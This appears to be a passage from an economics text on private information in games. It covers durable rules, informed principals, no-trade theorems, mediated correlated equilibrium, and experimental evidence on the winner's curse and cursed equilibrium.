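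Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, objects that a durable rule can be worse for every type than some alternative. In an example from Holmstrom and Myerson, each of two players is equally likely to be type a or b. A safe decision gives each of them 2, and a risky one gives each of them 3 if their types match and 0 if they don't. Always choosing the safe decision is durable. Choosing the risky decision only when the reported types match would give every type an expected payoff of 2.5 if both players reported honestly. But if each expects the other to report at random, reporting honestly gains a player nothing and the expected payoff from the second rule is only 1.75, so they vote to keep the first.

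Legros proposes a stricter test, in which no sequential equilibrium of the vote may make any type better off than under the original rule. Legros proves that such rules exist under some further conditions, but concedes that players should be able to make proposals themselves. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies what information leaks while informed players bargain over a rule. The leaks can limit what the players achieve, but how much depends on the procedure. Under at least one procedure, players who bargain after seeing their information can reach the same incentive-efficient outcomes as players who commit beforehand.

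### When the choice of rule gives the proposer away

In the investment game, a g-type does best under the contract that lets the player who reported g invest when the reports differ, and a b-type prefers the coin toss. Suppose one player chooses which of these two contracts to propose. If she proposes the first, the other player infers that she has seen g. That contract was incentive compatible when he didn't know her signal, but it no longer is. If he has seen b and reports it, she invests and he gets 0. If he claims g instead, they toss a coin and his expected payoff is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5.

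Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, describes a dilemma for a proposer with private information. To hide what she knows, she must propose the same rule whatever her type, but her type affects which rule she prefers. Myerson's answer is an "inscrutable" choice, in which all her types propose the same rule and she reports her type only after it takes effect. This does not limit her options, because a single rule can include whatever her different types would have proposed.

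Her types still have to compromise on that rule. Myerson's proposed compromises are *neutral optima*, which he defines as the smallest possible set of rules that the proposer's types would have no good reason to block. A rule is safe if the others would report honestly even if they knew her type, as they would under the coin-toss contract. A safe rule is a neutral optimum if no other incentive-compatible rule is at least as good for all her types and better for some.

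Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, stress that ordinary optimisation can't solve the problem, because the incentive constraints depend on what the others infer from the proposal. They propose a broader solution, which includes every neutral optimum, and interpret it as the proposer's favourite equilibrium. In *Neutral optimum in private-values settings* (2026), they show that neutral optima also pass a test they had proposed earlier when the players' values are private in a general sense.

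### Why informed traders refuse to bet

The contracts above create a gain for the players to share, whereas a bet only moves money between them, so each player must ask why the other is willing to accept it. The answer depends on the theorem that people with a common prior can't agree to disagree.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that two players with a common prior must give an event the same probability if the probabilities they give it are common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that she gives the event probability q and he gives it probability r. Let P be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge. P divides exactly into the signals she might have seen. She would give the event probability q after each of them, so its probability given P, which is an average of these, is also q. P also divides exactly into the signals he might have seen, so the same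 argument shows that the event's probability given P is r, and therefore q = r. In the investment game, if she announces 3/4 and he announces 1/4, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two players can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Suppose four states are equally likely and the event is that the state is 1 or 4. One player learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other learns only whether it is 4. In state 1, she gives the event probability 1/2 and he gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But he can't rule out state 3, where she wouldn't know whether his number was 1/3 or 1. If he announces 1/3, both know that the state isn't 4. If she then repeats 1/2, he can rule out state 3, where she would now have said 0, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

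Aumann accepted that people who respect each other do disagree, but he thought this was only weak evidence against common priors, because each may suspect the other of making systematic errors.

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) apply the same averaging to trade. Their example has two states, A and B, and a clue from 1 to 5 that the players see only in part.

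| Clue | Probability with state A | Probability with state B | She learns | He learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose a man and a woman can make a bet in which he pays her $1 in state A and she pays him $1 in state B. If the clue is 3, she thinks A has probability 2/3 and he thinks B has probability 2/3, so both want to bet.

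But he would refuse if he knew the clue was 1. So if she has learned "1 or 2" and he accepts, the clue must be 2, which favours him, and she should refuse. Likewise, she would refuse if the clue were 5, so he should refuse after learning "4 or 5". If she has learned "3 or 4", he will therefore accept only if the clue is 3, when the bet is even. If both are slightly risk-averse, they refuse.

The general *no-trade theorem* has four premises. The first is that, before anyone gets private information, no trade could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The two farmers with opposite harvests don't meet this condition until they have insured each other, so if they haven't, they may still have a good reason to trade after hearing imperfect forecasts. The second is that nobody enjoys risk for its own sake, because people who do might gamble on the clues themselves.

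The third premise is that the traders agree on how likely each clue is in each state. They can start with different probabilities for the states, because they have already made any bets those differences justify. But if one trader thinks a clue favours A and the other thinks it favours B, they may want to trade once they see it. The last premise is that when they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it.

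Under these premises, private information gives nobody a strict gain from trading, and strictly risk-averse traders don't trade at all. If some trade were acceptable to everyone and strictly better for someone, the traders could have agreed in advance to make it whenever the same facts became common knowledge, and otherwise do nothing. Before seeing their signals, nobody would expect to lose from this agreement and someone would expect to gain, which contradicts the first premise.

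Prices can still change even if nobody trades. Suppose both players in the investment game see g, and a market reopens for claims that pay 1 in the good state and claims that pay 1 in the bad one. Two g's are nine times as likely in the good state as in the bad one, so the relative price of the good-state claim rises ninefold in Milgrom and Stokey's fully revealing equilibrium. This conflicts with Hirshleifer's example, in which a speculator secretly learned the state and bought claims at the old prices. Everyone in that example started with the same amount of corn, so nobody needed insurance and her offers should have made the others suspicious. Milgrom and Stokey write that a trader with new information is never "small", in the sense of having no effect on prices.

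### What a mediator has to know

A mediator can help players who have no court to enforce a contract. She collects their reports and privately tells each player what to do, but they remain free to disobey. In a game from Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, two players without private information expect 2.5 each if they randomise independently and 3 each if they coordinate by tossing a coin both can see. With private recommendations, they can expect 3.33 each. Such a scheme is a *correlated equilibrium*, an idea from Aumann.

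A player who has seen her signal and heard her recommendation obeys if

Σ p₁(θ, t₂, a₂ | t₁, a₁) × [u₁(a₁, a₂, θ, t₁, t₂) − u₁(a′, a₂, θ, t₁, t₂)] ≥ 0

for every alternative action a′. Here a₁ is what the mediator tells her to do, a₂ is what he tells the other player to do, and the sum runs over everything she doesn't know. A scheme that meets this *obedience* condition for every player, type and recommendation is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, the concept that Bergemann and Morris developed in 2013 and 2016. The belief in the formula is again conditional, but on the recommendation as well as the signal.

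In the investment game, the contract that always lets the player who reported g invest when reports differ doesn't work as a set of recommendations from a mediator. A g-type told to wait can infer that the other player also saw g and is about to invest, so she joins him and gains 0.4. Under the coin-toss rule, a g-type told to wait can't tell whether the other player saw g or b, and she would lose 2 by joining him if he saw b. She expects to lose 0.5 by disobeying, so she waits.

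However, the coin toss works only if the mediator already knows both signals. If he has to ask, a g-type can claim b, which makes the other player less likely to invest, and then invest whatever the mediator tells her. This gives her an expected payoff of 2.5 − 3(5/16) = 1.5625, more than the 1.25 she expects from being honest and obedient. So a mediator who relies on reports must also deter players from lying and then disobeying. He can do so by choosing the player who reported g with a probability of two thirds, rather than one half, when the reports differ. A g-type then expects 1.3125 from being honest and obedient and at most 1.25 from any deviation.

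| What the mediator knows | g-type expects | b-type expects | Ex-ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.625 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Only the players' reports | 1.3125 | 0.125 | 0.71875 |
| Both signals | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.71875 |
| The state | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, if the state is good, the mediator tells one randomly chosen player to invest and the other to wait. If the state is bad, the mediator tells both to wait. A g-type who hears "wait" thinks the state is good with probability 3/5, so their expected payoff from investing would be 3/5 × 1 − 2/5 × 2 = −0.2.

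Bayes correlated equilibrium has no honesty constraint, because its mediator knows the state and every signal. It therefore allows some outcomes that informed players could not arrange by reporting to each other. Bergemann and Morris use it to rule out outcomes when an analyst doesn't know everything the players have learned. The mediator's recommendations represent the information the analyst is missing.

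If a real mediator chooses the scheme after learning the state, her choice may reveal the state, as in Myerson's dilemma. Skreta and Koessler find in *Informed Information Design* that the scheme she would have chosen in advance may not be optimal for her once she knows the state. This conflict disappears if each player has two actions and the higher action becomes more attractive to each player when another takes it. The investment game has two actions but fails the second condition, because one player's investment makes investing less attractive to the other.

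## Do people condition on their signals as the theory requires?

Often they don't. In experiments, many people respond to their own signals but neglect what other players' actions reveal about those players' signals. They are worst at making this inference when they have to imagine an action instead of observing it.

This differs from failing to update beliefs. In the investment game, a player who sees g but doesn't revise her view of what the other player saw has failed to learn from her own signal. She could instead judge both the state and the other player's likely action correctly, but miss what that action reveals about the state because she treats the two as unrelated.

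### The winner's curse

Unlike the painting in the earlier auction, which was worth something different to each bidder, an oil field is worth roughly the same to every company. Each company has only its own estimate of how much oil there is. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is usually too high, and the company that made it tends to win. So a bidder should work out what the field is worth given both her own estimate and the fact that, if she wins, nobody else was willing to bid more. Bidders who ignore what winning implies about the other estimates pay too much, and economists call this overpayment the *winner's curse*.

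In 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins to students. Each jar held $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

*The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) reports on experimental first-price auctions in which each bidder saw a signal near the item's true value. In one version, a signal was equally likely to be anywhere within $18 of that value. The highest signal then exceeds the true value by $10.80 on average with four bidders and by $13.50 with seven. In equilibrium, bidders allow for this by bidding about $18 less than their signals, so the winner's average profit is about $7.20 with four bidders and $4.50 with seven. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) reanalyses the data and reports that the actual winners made $4.15 on average with four bidders and lost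 $1.37 with seven.

Kagel and Levin concluded that equilibrium theory describes auctions with three or four bidders well but fails with six or seven, where bidding is more aggressive. They also found that public information about the item's value raised the seller's revenue only when bidders had avoided the winner's curse.

Experience helps, but learning can be slow. Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, found that "super-experienced" bidders had largely overcome the winner's curse and responded as the theory predicts when one bidder knew more than the rest. In a related bargaining experiment that Eyster and Rabin describe, 20 rounds with feedback lowered the average offer only from 0.57 to 0.55, even though the best offer was 0.

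Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau studied American oil and gas leases and found that 13 of 18 firms would have earned more by cutting all their bids by some constant proportion. Firms profited overall but lost money in auctions with seven or more bidders. In a later study, Hendricks and Porter looked at firms whose rivals owned neighbouring tracts and so knew more. These firms lost $2.69 million on average when no neighbour bid, and made $0.78 million when one did. They lost an average of $0.42 million over all auctions, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a profit.

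### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin turned the winner's curse into a general theory. In their *cursed equilibrium*, each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number χ (chi) between 0 and 1 measures the mistake.

Take two players again, and let s₂(a₂ | t₂) be the probability that his type t₂ takes action a₂. Given her type t₁, the average probability that he takes this action is

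s̄₂(a₂ | t₁) = Σ p₁(θ, t₂ | t₁) × s₂(a₂ | t₂)

where the sum runs over the states and his types. In a cursed equilibrium, each of her types chooses the action a that maximises

Σ p₁(θ, t₂ | t₁) × [χ s̄₂(a₂ | t₁) + (1 − χ) s₂(a₂ | t₂)] × u₁(a, a₂, θ, t₁, t₂)

where the sum also runs over his actions. If χ is 0, this is the ordinary Bayesian equilibrium condition. If χ is 1, she is *fully cursed* and acts as if all his types behaved alike. Her belief p₁ is correct in either case, so the theory leaves no room for errors in updating on her own signal.

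Cursedness changes nothing in the original investment game, because her expected payoff doesn't depend on how his action is connected with the state. Her expected payoff does depend on this connection if the loss of 3 applies only in the good state. If he invests only on g, investing is then worth about 0.81 to her when she is a g-type, but she values it at 0.95 if χ is 1/2 and at 1.09 if she is fully cursed.

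Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed and Bayesian equilibria coincide whenever learning the other players' types would not change a player's expected payoff from any combination of actions. This condition holds in the painting auction, where each bidder knows her own value. They also prove that every finite game has a cursed equilibrium for every χ, because a cursed equilibrium is a Bayesian equilibrium of a game with suitably altered payoffs.

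The theory doesn't always predict that people pay too much. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman asked subjects to make an offer for a firm whose owner knows its value. The firm is worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the owner, who sells if the offer exceeds what the firm is worth to him. All values in the range are equally likely.

| Owner's value | Bayesian offer | Fully cursed offer | Average offer made |
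|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 to 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A cursed buyer thinks that the firms she can buy are of average quality, whatever she offers. She is therefore too optimistic about what she gets for a low offer, and she doesn't see that a higher offer attracts better firms. With values from 1.5 to 6, she offers too much because of this optimism. With values from 0.5 to 1, she should offer enough to attract every owner, but she offers too little because she sees too little benefit in raising her offer. With values from 1 to 3, the two effects cancel. The subjects' offers moved in the predicted direction each time, though they overshot even the fully cursed offers in the last two rows.

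Christopher Avery and Kagel ran a two-bidder auction that makes some other explanations unlikely. Each bidder saw a number between 1 and 4, the item was worth the sum of the two numbers, and the winner paid the other's bid. In equilibrium, a bidder bids twice her number, because if she only just wins, her rival has the same number. A fully cursed bidder bids her own number plus 2.5, the average of the other's possible numbers.

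| | Bid with a signal of 1 | Bid with a signal of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian equilibrium | 2 | 8 |
| Fully cursed equilibrium | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Inexperienced bidders, fitted line | 3.95 | 6.95 |
| Experienced bidders, fitted line | 3.33 | 7.26 |

Bidders couldn't be overconfident about their information, since each knew her half of the value exactly. Risk aversion doesn't affect the equilibrium either. For the 14 experienced bidders, Eyster and Rabin estimate χ at 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.67. For the 23 inexperienced ones, the best fit is 1.48, above the maximum the theory allows, partly because some bid more than the item could be worth. Eyster and Rabin concede that a tendency to bid near the middle of the range would produce the same pattern, but argue that it can't explain overbidding in most other auctions.

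Their analysis also suggests that bidders in Kagel and Levin's small auctions may earn profits without understanding the problem any better than bidders in the large ones. In most of the auctions with four to seven bidders, the best-fitting χ is between about 0.4 and 0.9, and it doesn't rise with the number of bidders. But the same mistake costs more in larger auctions. With signals within $18 of the true value, fully cursed bidders would lose about $1.80 per auction with four bidders and about $8.40 with seven. With three bidders, however, people bid even more than fully cursed bidders would.

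Cursedness would also allow bets that the no-trade theorem rules out. Suppose a woman and a man are offered a bet that depends on which of three equally likely states has occurred. She learns only whether the state is 1, and he learns only whether it is 3. In the bet, she pays him 1 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and he pays her 1 in state 3. He refuses only if he knows the state is 3, so she can never win. But if χ is 1/2 and she knows only that the state is 2 or 3, she thinks he accepts with probability 3/4 in state 2 and 1/4 in state 3. Her perceived expected gain is then (−0.2 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4)/2 = 0.05, so she accepts. Eyster and Rabin knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

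### Errors that cursedness leaves unexplained

Gary Charness and Dan Levin removed the other player. In one treatment, a subject made an offer for a card drawn from 100, half of them worth 20 and half worth 119. If the offer was at least the card's value, the subject paid it and received one and a half times that value. An offer of 20 gains 10 half the time, while an offer of 119 gains 59.5 half the time and loses 89 the other half, so 20 is the better offer. A cursed subject also prefers to offer 20, because she thinks an offer of 20 will buy her a card of average value. Yet about half the subjects offered 119, so some of what looks like the winner's curse must have another cause.

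Brocas, Carrillo and Castro, in *Second-Price Common Value Auctions with Uncertainty*, also found more overbidding than the standard winner's curse implies. Their subjects reacted too little to both private and public information, which may reflect a failure to use the information itself. Cursed equilibrium and level-k, a model of players who reason only a few steps ahead, each explained some features of the data.

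Voting experiments give mixed support for cursedness. On a jury that needs a unanimous vote to convict, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes guilty, which is evidence of guilt. A cursed juror overlooks this and relies too much on her own signal. In an experiment by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, 48 percent of jurors with an innocent signal on six-person juries voted guilty, fewer than the 65 percent in equilibrium, as cursedness predicts. But on three-person juries, 36 percent did, slightly more than the 31 percent in equilibrium.

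The definition of cursed equilibrium has two problems. It treats a player as cursed about signals that others receive at the start, but not about moves that others have seen and she hasn't, so an analyst can change the prediction by rewriting a signal as the move of a fictitious extra player. The definition also takes no account of whether a player has seen the action she should learn from. In both Bayesian and cursed equilibrium, an auction in which bidders watch one another drop out brings in more money than a sealed-bid one, but it brought in less in a laboratory test by Levin, Kagel and Jean-François Richard. Eyster and Rabin suggest that bidders may more easily understand what a low bid means when they see someone drop out.

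### Hypothetical and observed actions

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, tested this idea directly in an experiment with 237 students. Each subject votes alongside two computers on the colour of a ball, which the computer selects from a jar of ten. The subject knows the jar's mix of red and blue, but only the voting computers see the ball. If it is red, both vote Red. If it is blue, each votes Blue with a probability that the subject also knows. The subject gets $2 if the majority vote matches the ball's colour.

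She should vote Blue even if most of the balls are red. When the ball is red, the computers already form a majority for Red, so her vote makes no difference. When it is blue, only a Blue vote can help. Suppose seven of the ten balls are red and each computer votes Blue half the time after seeing a blue ball. She wins with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.775 if she votes Red, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.925 if she votes Blue. She can work this out without guessing anyone's strategy or doing any difficult updating.

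By the 40th round, only 19 percent of the 60 subjects who got no feedback had settled on the right vote, compared with 47 percent of the 58 who saw the results after each round. Hints in the form of questions about when a vote matters made little difference. A written explanation of the answer raised the success rate from 28 to 57 percent without feedback and from 52 to 62 percent with it.

Another 58 subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. If the votes differed, the ball had to be blue, and about three quarters of the subjects worked this out. Esponda and Vespa then asked them to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. Of those who had worked it out, 79 percent gave the wrong advice, failing to draw the same inference from votes they had to imagine.

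In a third version, the computers' votes were unrelated to the ball's colour. A subject won if at least one of the three votes matched the ball. At least one computer always voted Red, so only a Blue vote could help, but 65 percent of 61 subjects failed to see this. In cursed equilibrium, people make mistakes because they neglect the link between others' actions and private information, but these subjects made mistakes when the other voters had no information about the ball.

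*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports that between 50 and 80 percent of subjects chose wrongly, depending on feedback. Confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation. The *Online Appendix* reports that about 90 percent of subjects who were paid for correct answers passed a test of the instructions, and that keeping the jar and the voting rule the same in every round didn't improve the results.

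Cohen and Li (2022, last revised July 2025) build this distinction into their *sequential cursed equilibrium*, in which players neglect information from hypothetical events but draw inferences from events they observe. Players can also be cursed about information from earlier moves in the game, which addresses Eyster and Rabin's worry about treating signals and unseen moves differently.

### A full plan or a single choice

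If people reason differently about events that haven't happened, the action they plan for a signal may also differ from the one they take once they see it. For players who maximise expected utility, the two actions should agree in any finite game where every signal has positive probability.

In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) compare the beliefs people state for a signal they might see with those they state after seeing it, with no opponent to reason about. The two differ, although they should be equal by Bayes' rule. The experiment separates the effect of imagining a signal from the effect of comparing several possible signals at once. The latest version reports that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative, and that comparison is harder when the signals are asymmetric.

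A small difference like this can change a decision. In the investment game, a lone investor who has seen b gives the good state a probability of 1/4 and waits. If she is asked beforehand what she would do after b, she may discount the imagined signal and put the probability at 0.4. Investing then seems worth 0.4, so she plans to invest. Her plan would satisfy the ex-ante condition as she sees it, but she would want to abandon it after seeing b.

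Experimenters can collect subjects' choices in two ways. With the *strategy method*, they ask each subject what she would do in response to each thing she might learn. With the *direct-response method*, they tell her what has happened and ask for one choice. In 2011, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. Subjects tended to punish others less when they planned the punishment in advance, which suggests that anger matters more once the offence has happened.

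These comparisons mostly concern responses to another player's move, so they are only indirect evidence about how people respond to private signals. Asking people for a full plan could also improve their reasoning, since they have to consider each case in turn. Esponda and Vespa avoided the strategy method because they thought it might teach their subjects to think hypothetically.

### How people interpret silence

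Unravelling depends on the listener treating silence as bad news. Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Palfrey tested this with sellers who knew what their items were worth to buyers. Each value from 1 to 125 cents was equally likely. A seller could reveal the value or conceal it, but couldn't lie. Buyers then bid in a first-price auction.

If buyers are fully rational, only a seller whose item is worth 1 cent has no reason to reveal its value. In a cursed equilibrium, sellers conceal any value below (125χ + 1)/(1 + χ), which is about 42 cents if χ is 1/2 and 63 cents if χ is 1. In the experiment, sellers concealed 85 of 240 values. The concealed items were worth 31 cents on average, and the winning bids for them averaged 39 cents. Among subjects who had played more than ten times, sellers concealed only 32 of 120 values, but buyers still paid 27 cents for items worth 23.

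Some of this overpayment may not be caused by silence, because people also bid too much in first-price auctions when they know their own values. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) avoids this problem by using a simple game between one sender and one receiver, and asking both what they believe. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were right on average. Receivers acted in line with their own stated beliefs, but they often believed that withheld news was better than it was. So unravelling stopped mainly because receivers drew the wrong inference from silence, and senders took advantage of it. Receivers were not sceptical enough when they had no repeated feedback.

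The sellers in Forsythe and colleagues' study were less accurate. Buyers bid about 39 cents for concealed items, so a seller should have concealed only items worth less than that, which average about 20 cents. The items sellers actually concealed averaged 31 cents, which suggests that they thought buyers were even more credulous than they were.

### Sharing in laboratory duopolies

According to the theory of sharing agreements, firms that sell identical products and are unsure of demand should refuse to pool their signals. In *Information Sharing and Tacit Collusion in Laboratory Duopoly Markets*, Cason and Mason (1999) ran 45 duopolies with uncertain demand, in which the same sellers met repeatedly. Sellers generally shared information when they could, and in some demand conditions they then produced less.

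Cason and Mason think risk aversion is a likely reason, since sharing reduces a seller's uncertainty about demand. Firms in the theory care only about average profit, and the advantage of secrecy can be very small. In the duopoly with t = 1/2, it is only about 0.15 percent, so even a slight dislike of uncertainty might outweigh it.

Sellers who meet repeatedly have another reason to share information. Some appeared to withhold it to punish rivals who wouldn't collude, a threat that firms meeting only once can't make. But output choices were similar in the control treatments, so it is doubtful that sharing held production down.
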